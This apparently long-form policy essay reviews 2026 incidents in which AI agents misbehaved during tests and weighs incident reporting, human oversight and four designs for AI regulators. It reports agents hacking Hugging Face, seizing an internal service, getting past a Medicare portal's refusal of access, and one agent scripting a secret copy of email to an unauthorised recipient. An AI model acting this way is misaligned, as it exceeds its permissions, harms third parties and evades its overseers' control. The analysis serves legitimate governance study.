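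Kwon gave an account, admitted fault and described changes, which is much of what Baum and colleagues mean by answering for an agent. It is less clear who inside OpenAI was responsible, because its technical report attributes the advice of 27 June only to "on-call response staff". This spared a junior employee the kind of blame that fell on Uber's operator, but it also means the public cannot tell who had the authority to overrule that advice.

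In Australia the government was still considering whether the breach had broken the law, and it plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

### What could a human overseer have caught?

Nobody could have approved the agents' actions one at a time. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events from the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). A reviewer spending 30 seconds on each event would need about 142 hours, longer than the attack lasted.

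But an overseer did not need to read them all, because OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble three times before the break-in, and on 27 June they knew which test was causing it. Somebody could have stopped the test, but the staff misjudged what the activity meant. Even after the failure of 5 July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise how significant the agents' communication was. If OpenAI had kept its hacking tests suspended after that failure, the agents that attacked Hugging Face would not have been running.

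OpenAI points out that this is easier to see in hindsight. A company that runs tens of thousands of agents will get many alerts, and the published accounts do not include the number of false alarms the same staff were handling.

OpenAI says its current monitoring, in which AI systems examine agents' reasoning and actions, would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. This is a weak test of the monitoring, because OpenAI expanded it after studying this incident. An earlier alert also would not have helped if staff had responded as they did in June.

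OpenAI's change to the default response may matter more. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, and it is working on tools to end a test automatically if nobody responds. Staff uncertainty allowed the agents to continue in June but should now lead to a pause, which brings the human role closer to Baum and Laux's "gate".

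In the Medicare case, an overseer would have had to find one run among what OpenAI described as billions. A rule set beforehand had a better chance of working, because the portal had refused the agent access, and OpenAI could have required the agent to stop after a refusal and ask a person. But agents that browse the web constantly meet paywalls and login pages, so referring every refusal to a person would soon cause approval fatigue. The rule would have to apply only when an agent tried to get past a refusal.

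Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests and that unintended use of the internet sets off an alarm. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reported that this had let the company tell the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. One fast notification is encouraging, but it does not show how many incidents the alarm misses.

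### What would a reporting duty have changed?

Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies now decide how, when and what to report. Applying New York's 72-hour and California's 15-day reporting deadlines to the OpenAI cases gives an estimate of the effect of removing that choice. The estimate assumes that the incidents would be reportable and that each deadline runs from when the company discovers the incident.

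In the Medicare incident, a 72-hour deadline running from 12 August would have brought the report forward from 10 September to 15 August, and a 15-day deadline to 27 August. Neither would have shortened the eight weeks before OpenAI noticed the incident. The report also waited in a public inbox and then took another week to reach the AI Safety Institute. A law could address that delay by specifying who must receive such reports.

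A duty to notify victims would have changed little for Hugging Face, because OpenAI told the company on the day it made the connection. A duty to report serious containment failures could have applied earlier, when staff found on 5 July that agents had taken over an internal service. With a 72-hour deadline, a report would have reached a regulator by 8 July, three days before the break-in, but the regulator would have had to understand it and intervene almost at once to prevent the break-in. With a 15-day deadline, the report could have arrived as late as 20 July, after the attack was over.

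The definition of an incident therefore matters as much as the deadline. California's law counts loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, although some cases in which a model deceives its developer also qualify. The Medicare breach would probably fall outside that definition. A broader one could include near misses, such as one that OpenAI disclosed voluntarily on 18 November. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, an OpenAI agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them.

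A duty to report that begins only when a company discovers an incident can also reward companies for not looking. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching its old records, which it says costs more than $500,000 a day. A less thorough company would have had nothing to report. Legislators could reduce this problem by requiring developers to keep and search these records, and by treating companies that report promptly more leniently.

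Reports are also of limited use unless somebody investigates them. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's findings (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*). METR's experience at OpenAI is a reason to give investigators a legal right of access, since a company that invites them can also limit their access.

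Rules for the largest developers would still leave out many agents. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue for independent reporting that also covers agents built on models anyone can download. They note that by early 2026 developers had released hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents, many of them for finance and business. The developer of a downloadable model may never learn what an agent built on it has done.

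### What test incidents cannot show

These cases do not show how often customers' agents break into other systems. OpenAI's tests ran without the safeguards of its commercial products, and the main model in the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent and never intended to release. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the automated reviewer it offers customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. Nobody outside the company has reported confirming this.

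The test setting explains the attack on Hugging Face more fully than it explains the Medicare agent's behaviour. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had been told to hack, though not to hack that company. The Medicare agent was given an ordinary research question that a customer might ask, but it lacked the safeguards a customer's agent would have.

Incident counts are no better as a guide to risk. *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* (Mawson, 2026) reports that the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database had recorded 30 cases since 2022. The TechRadar article counts roughly 30 disclosures by four companies between July and October, about half of which affected outsiders, and its author's own tally exceeds 80. The totals depend on what each source counts as an incident and how hard the companies searched. None of the sources gives the number of comparable runs that went well, which is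 needed to calculate a failure rate.

The small number of reports from ordinary use is not reassuring either, because incidents there may go undetected. OpenAI could find the Medicare breach weeks later because it had kept records of its own runs. When an agent runs on a customer's computers, its developer may have no such records, and the customer may have no reason to look for a breach. OpenAI and Anthropic began their large reviews only after Hugging Face had caught an intruder.

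## Would a single AI regulator do better?

Two committees of the UK Parliament called for a new AI regulator in autumn 2026, while the government preferred to rely on existing regulators. A new regulator would help only if it could inspect a system, order changes to it and stop it. Governments can give those powers to one agency, to several, or partly to private auditors.

### Booking a doctor under four designs

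Suppose a British company sells an agent that arranges private medical appointments. A patient describes his symptoms, and the agent decides how soon he should see a doctor, chooses a clinic and pays from his bank account. The agent runs on another company's general-purpose model. It books a man with chest pain an appointment three weeks away and pays the clinic twice. The long wait could have arisen because the model assesses symptoms poorly, or because the British company told the agent to favour clinics that pay it a commission.

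| Design | Who can inspect | Who can order a change | Who can stop the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single AI agency | The agency, for both the model and the agent | The agency | The agency |
| Existing regulators with a coordinating body | The medicines, financial and data protection regulators, each in its own field | The same regulators | Each can stop its own part; the coordinating body can stop nothing |
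| Central authority for models, sectoral regulators for uses | The central authority for the model, the others for the agent | The same division | The central authority can withdraw the model; the others can stop their own parts |
| Licensed private auditors under public supervision | The auditor, whose work a public authority checks | The auditor, but only as a condition of its certificate | The public authority, or the auditor if the law forbids sale without a certificate |

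A single agency could examine the model, the instructions and the payment in one investigation, but it would need doctors to tell it whether three weeks was a reasonable wait. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) already has that kind of expertise and could probably act, because software that judges how urgently a patient needs care is likely to count as a medical device. Under the second design, the MHRA could stop the system from judging symptoms and the Financial Conduct Authority could halt the payments. A coordinating body could only encourage them to work together.

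The third design works well if investigators can trace the wait to one cause. If the model was at fault, the central authority could make the developer fix the model for every product that uses it. If the commission was at fault, the sectoral regulators would be responsible. A private auditor might have found either fault before the agent went on sale, but the man's safety would then depend on somebody acting on the findings.

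### The case for one agency

In 2016 the American lawyer Matthew Scherer proposed a federal agency that would certify AI systems as safe. Companies would have limited liability for harm caused by certified systems, but would be liable for harm caused by uncertified ones even if they had not been careless. The agency could not ban uncertified systems, so the appointment company could skip certification if it was willing to pay for any harm its system caused.

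*An FDA for Algorithms* (Tutt, 2017) proposes an agency that could bar companies from selling certain complex and dangerous algorithms until they had shown that the algorithms were safe and effective for their intended use. The agency would not review most software. It could also attach conditions to its approval. For example, it might approve the appointment agent for routine check-ups but not for chest pain, and penalise the company if it marketed the agent for both.

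Tutt gives two main reasons for giving this power to a single agency. The same algorithm can turn up in many fields, so separate agencies might treat it differently in a car and in a drone, and what one agency learned would not readily reach the others. Sectoral agencies may also lack the expertise or the motivation to deal with algorithms. He borrows this second argument from Oren Bar-Gill and Elizabeth Warren, who had used it to argue for a US consumer finance agency. Bank regulators had little interest in using their authority to protect borrowers, and the Federal Trade Commission, which was interested, lacked the authority.

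General-purpose models have strengthened the first reason, because the appointment agent and the recruitment agent could now run on the same model. The second reason is weaker for medicine, where the regulator exists to protect patients.

Approval before sale can be very demanding. One of Tutt's sample standards requires 95% statistical confidence that a self-driving car has fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. If fatal accidents happen independently at a constant rate λ, the chance of driving *m* miles without one is e<sup>−λ*m*</sup>. At 1.13 per 100 million miles, this chance falls to 5% after about 265 million miles, so a developer would have to drive that far without a fatal accident to meet the standard.

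The appointment agent is easier to test because a company can simulate patients. The company would need about 30,000 simulated cases without a mistake to show with the same confidence that the agent misjudges fewer than one urgent case in 10,000. But real patients may describe their symptoms less clearly than simulated ones, and the company would have to repeat the test whenever the developer changed the model.

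### What the British proposals would create

The AI Authority proposed in the UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill* is closer to a coordinating body than to Tutt's agency. Its job would be to make existing regulators take account of AI, align their approaches, look for gaps between them and accredit independent auditors. Lord Holmes, the Conservative peer behind the Bill, described it in Hansard's *Second Reading* (2024) as an "agile, right-sized regulator" that would look across all other regulators. He asked where someone should go after an AI system wrongly leaves them off a job shortlist.

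The Bill would not really show whether a single regulator would do better, because the Authority would have no express power to decide complaints or stop a system. JD Supra, a legal publisher, criticised the lack of any effective way to monitor or penalise businesses, although ministers could create offences later. Ministers could also dissolve the Authority by regulations, subject to a vote in both Houses. Holmes reintroduced the Bill in March 2025, and Westminster Brief (2025) lists no progress beyond its first reading.

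Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights made a much stronger proposal in September 2026. Its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks posed by AI* called for a single independent body where people could raise concerns about any use of AI. According to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*, the body could test systems, approve high-risk uses in advance, block a launch, order a product off the market and grant remedies in individual cases at little cost to the victim. The man with chest pain would therefore have one place to complain about both the wait and the double payment.

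The committee's claim that UK regulators cannot test AI systems before release or prevent their release is too sweeping. For example, Reed and colleagues say the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for something close to a driving test for self-driving vehicles. The criticism applies better to general-purpose models, whose developers deal with the AI Security Institute voluntarily. The committee wants the law to make these developers submit new models for testing.

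In November the House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee focused on those models in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The committee wants a regulator separate from the Institute, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, the Institute would supply technical evidence and the regulator would enforce the rules. Unlike an authority that acts only when a product goes on sale, this regulator could pause high-risk training and testing. OpenAI's agents were in a test when they attacked Hugging Face, so the power to pause testing would have been relevant if somebody had told the regulator in time.

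The government has adopted neither plan. In its response to the human rights committee on 20 November, it stressed the role of existing regulators. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham then told MPs he wanted international agreement on AI safeguards before dedicated legislation, which has no timetable. His proposed safeguards, set out in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, include letting independent experts check how developers manage risk.

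### The case against

A single regulator may not understand the fields in which people use AI. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, warn that one regulator for every sector could impose the same approach on healthcare and legal services. The Information Commissioner's Office told the human rights committee that it did not consider AI's challenges to data protection insurmountable under current law. The regulators who gave evidence in February asked for closer cooperation and more money, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. Regulators have an interest in keeping their powers, so readers should treat their evidence with some caution. However, a new agency would also have a resource problem if it did not receive enough money.

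Some sectoral regulators are already adapting. Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026) reports that in October the UK government accepted all 44 recommendations of a national commission on AI in healthcare. The MHRA will focus more on monitoring products after they go on sale, because medical software may change often and work differently from one hospital to another. In its AI Airlock scheme, companies test AI medical devices under its supervision. For the appointment agent, this work could achieve more in the next two years than a single AI regulator that has yet to be set up.

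Creating a regulator takes time. The EU proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the duties for high-risk systems will start in December 2027 at the earliest. In the United States, President Trump could also veto a bill to create a new agency. Rob Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks large cross-party majorities may exist for narrower measures, such as compulsory incident reporting and "kill switches".

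AI companies might also capture a single agency, so that it came to serve their interests. Tutt himself accepts that two agencies are harder to capture than one, and would let sectoral agencies keep their main responsibilities alongside the new one. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, adds that an "FDA for AI" could encourage "check-box certification" and distract from the powers existing authorities already have.

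A single agency would not end boundary disputes either. It would have to decide whether the double payment came from the AI agent or from the clinic's ordinary billing software, which another regulator would oversee. Lord Harper, a former Conservative minister, told the Lords in June that he opposes a single AI regulator and wants existing ones to apply common principles (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In 2020, before agents could make bookings and payments, the UK's Committee on Standards in Public Life also concluded that the country did not need a new AI regulator (ITPro, *MPs claim AI 'doesn't need' a new regulator*).

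### Medicines, banks and aircraft

No country has tried all four designs on AI, so the best available evidence comes from other fields. Tutt's model is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* recounts that a toxic medicine killed about 100 Americans in 1937, and that a year later Congress let the FDA review new drugs before companies could sell them. This history supports approval before sale more than centralisation, because the FDA is a sectoral regulator. It can compare one drug trial with another, whereas an AI agency would have to assess cars, school tutors and booking agents.

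Bar-Gill and Warren wanted a consumer finance agency, and it opened in 2011 as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. As they had hoped, it had both the authority and the motivation to protect borrowers. But centralisation also made this federal protection easier to halt. In February 2025, after a change of president, the bureau's acting director told staff to stop nearly all their work.

Britain merged most of its financial regulators into the Financial Services Authority around the turn of the century. The Authority later admitted that it had supervised Northern Rock badly before the bank collapsed, and in 2013 the government split the Authority into two main regulators, one for the soundness of banks and one for their conduct. The United States had kept many separate regulators and went through the same financial crisis, so neither arrangement was enough to prevent it.

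Aviation shows why a second authority with its own power to stop a product can matter, even when the first is expert and well established. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the work to certify the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. After the second crash, China and the European Union grounded the aircraft before the United States did.

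Existing agencies also appear to have a poor record of carrying out the AI tasks they are given. Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, checked 45 requirements that a statute and two executive orders had placed on the US government. Using public information, they could verify implementation of fewer than 40%. Some agencies may have complied without publishing anything, and many of the requirements concerned the government's own use of AI.

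This evidence favours having a central authority regulate general-purpose models while sectoral regulators oversee their uses. This arrangement would keep together the few people who can test advanced models and leave doctors to judge whether the man should have waited three weeks. The EU comes closest to this design, but Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents complicate its division of powers and could delay intervention. Legislators could reduce the delay by letting any authority that finds a serious danger suspend the whole agent for a few days while the others work out who is responsible.

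### Who chooses the auditor?

Governments short of expert staff can use private auditors to oversee more AI systems. In 2026 California passed two laws on private AI auditing, which Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) summarises in terms favourable to the state's governor. Senate Bill 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess the safety and risks of AI systems. Assembly Bill 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

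These laws deal mainly with who may audit. In November, advisers to Governor Gavin Newsom recommended going further by requiring companies to undergo independent testing against state standards during training, development and deployment, and by letting the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. If the legislature agrees, California will have something close to the full fourth design, with private inspectors and a public authority that can act on what they find.

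Registration alone does not make an auditor independent. If the appointment company chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor has a reason to avoid findings that would lose it the contract. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment on this problem with auditors who measured factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. When factories hired their own auditors, as was usual, the auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The researchers assigned some auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked part of their work. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited polluted less.

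California could copy that arrangement, with a fund that all developers pay into and an office that assigns the auditors. But pollution is easier to recheck than an AI model's safety, because a second inspector can measure the same chimney. The state would need agreed tests before it could tell an honest AI auditor from a lenient one.

The White House accord falls well short of this because the companies choose their own auditors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also promised in September that his company would host outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. In November, Amodei called for AI legislation to include auditing and independent evaluators (IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*).

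Evaluators who work inside a company could notice problems as they develop. They might have questioned the decision in June to let OpenAI's hacking test continue, whereas METR arrived after the attack and had six days. But after months inside a company, evaluators may adopt its staff's assumptions, and the company could end the arrangement at any time. They would need a legal right of access, as outside investigators would. A fixed term and permission to report directly to a regulator would make them more independent, but they would still have to rely on the regulator to stop anything the company was doing.

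### What no regulator could fix

Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026) reports that the human rights committee said a "human in the loop" is not enough if that person lacks the information or independence to scrutinise the result. A regulator with the right powers could address both problems by making the appointment company show its reviewer each patient's symptoms, free her from sales targets and give her enough time. It could also plant mistaken bookings and measure how many she catches. But it could not keep her alert enough through a thousand routine bookings to notice if the next is for a man with chest pain.

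Legal powers also cannot give a regulator knowledge that nobody has. An inspector could ask the agent why it chose a three-week wait, but Reed and colleagues caution that a language model's plausible explanation of its reasoning may have no connection with the truth. A regulator could help by making the model's developer and the appointment company share what they know, but some faults appear only once the agent is dealing with patients.

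Regulators have limited attention too. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that checking agents occasionally does not equip an authority to intervene in their actions as they happen. With constant monitoring, the authority would receive alerts from thousands of agents, and its staff would have to pick out the serious ones, which OpenAI's staff failed to do in June. The AI Security Institute has warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them, though it is "highly uncertain" about the pace.

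The clinic can refund the second payment, but three weeks may be too long for the patient. An order to stop the agent would protect later patients but not him. He would have been safer if the company had programmed the agent to send anyone with chest pain to the emergency services. Under any of the four designs, a regulator could have required this only if somebody had thought of it beforehand.
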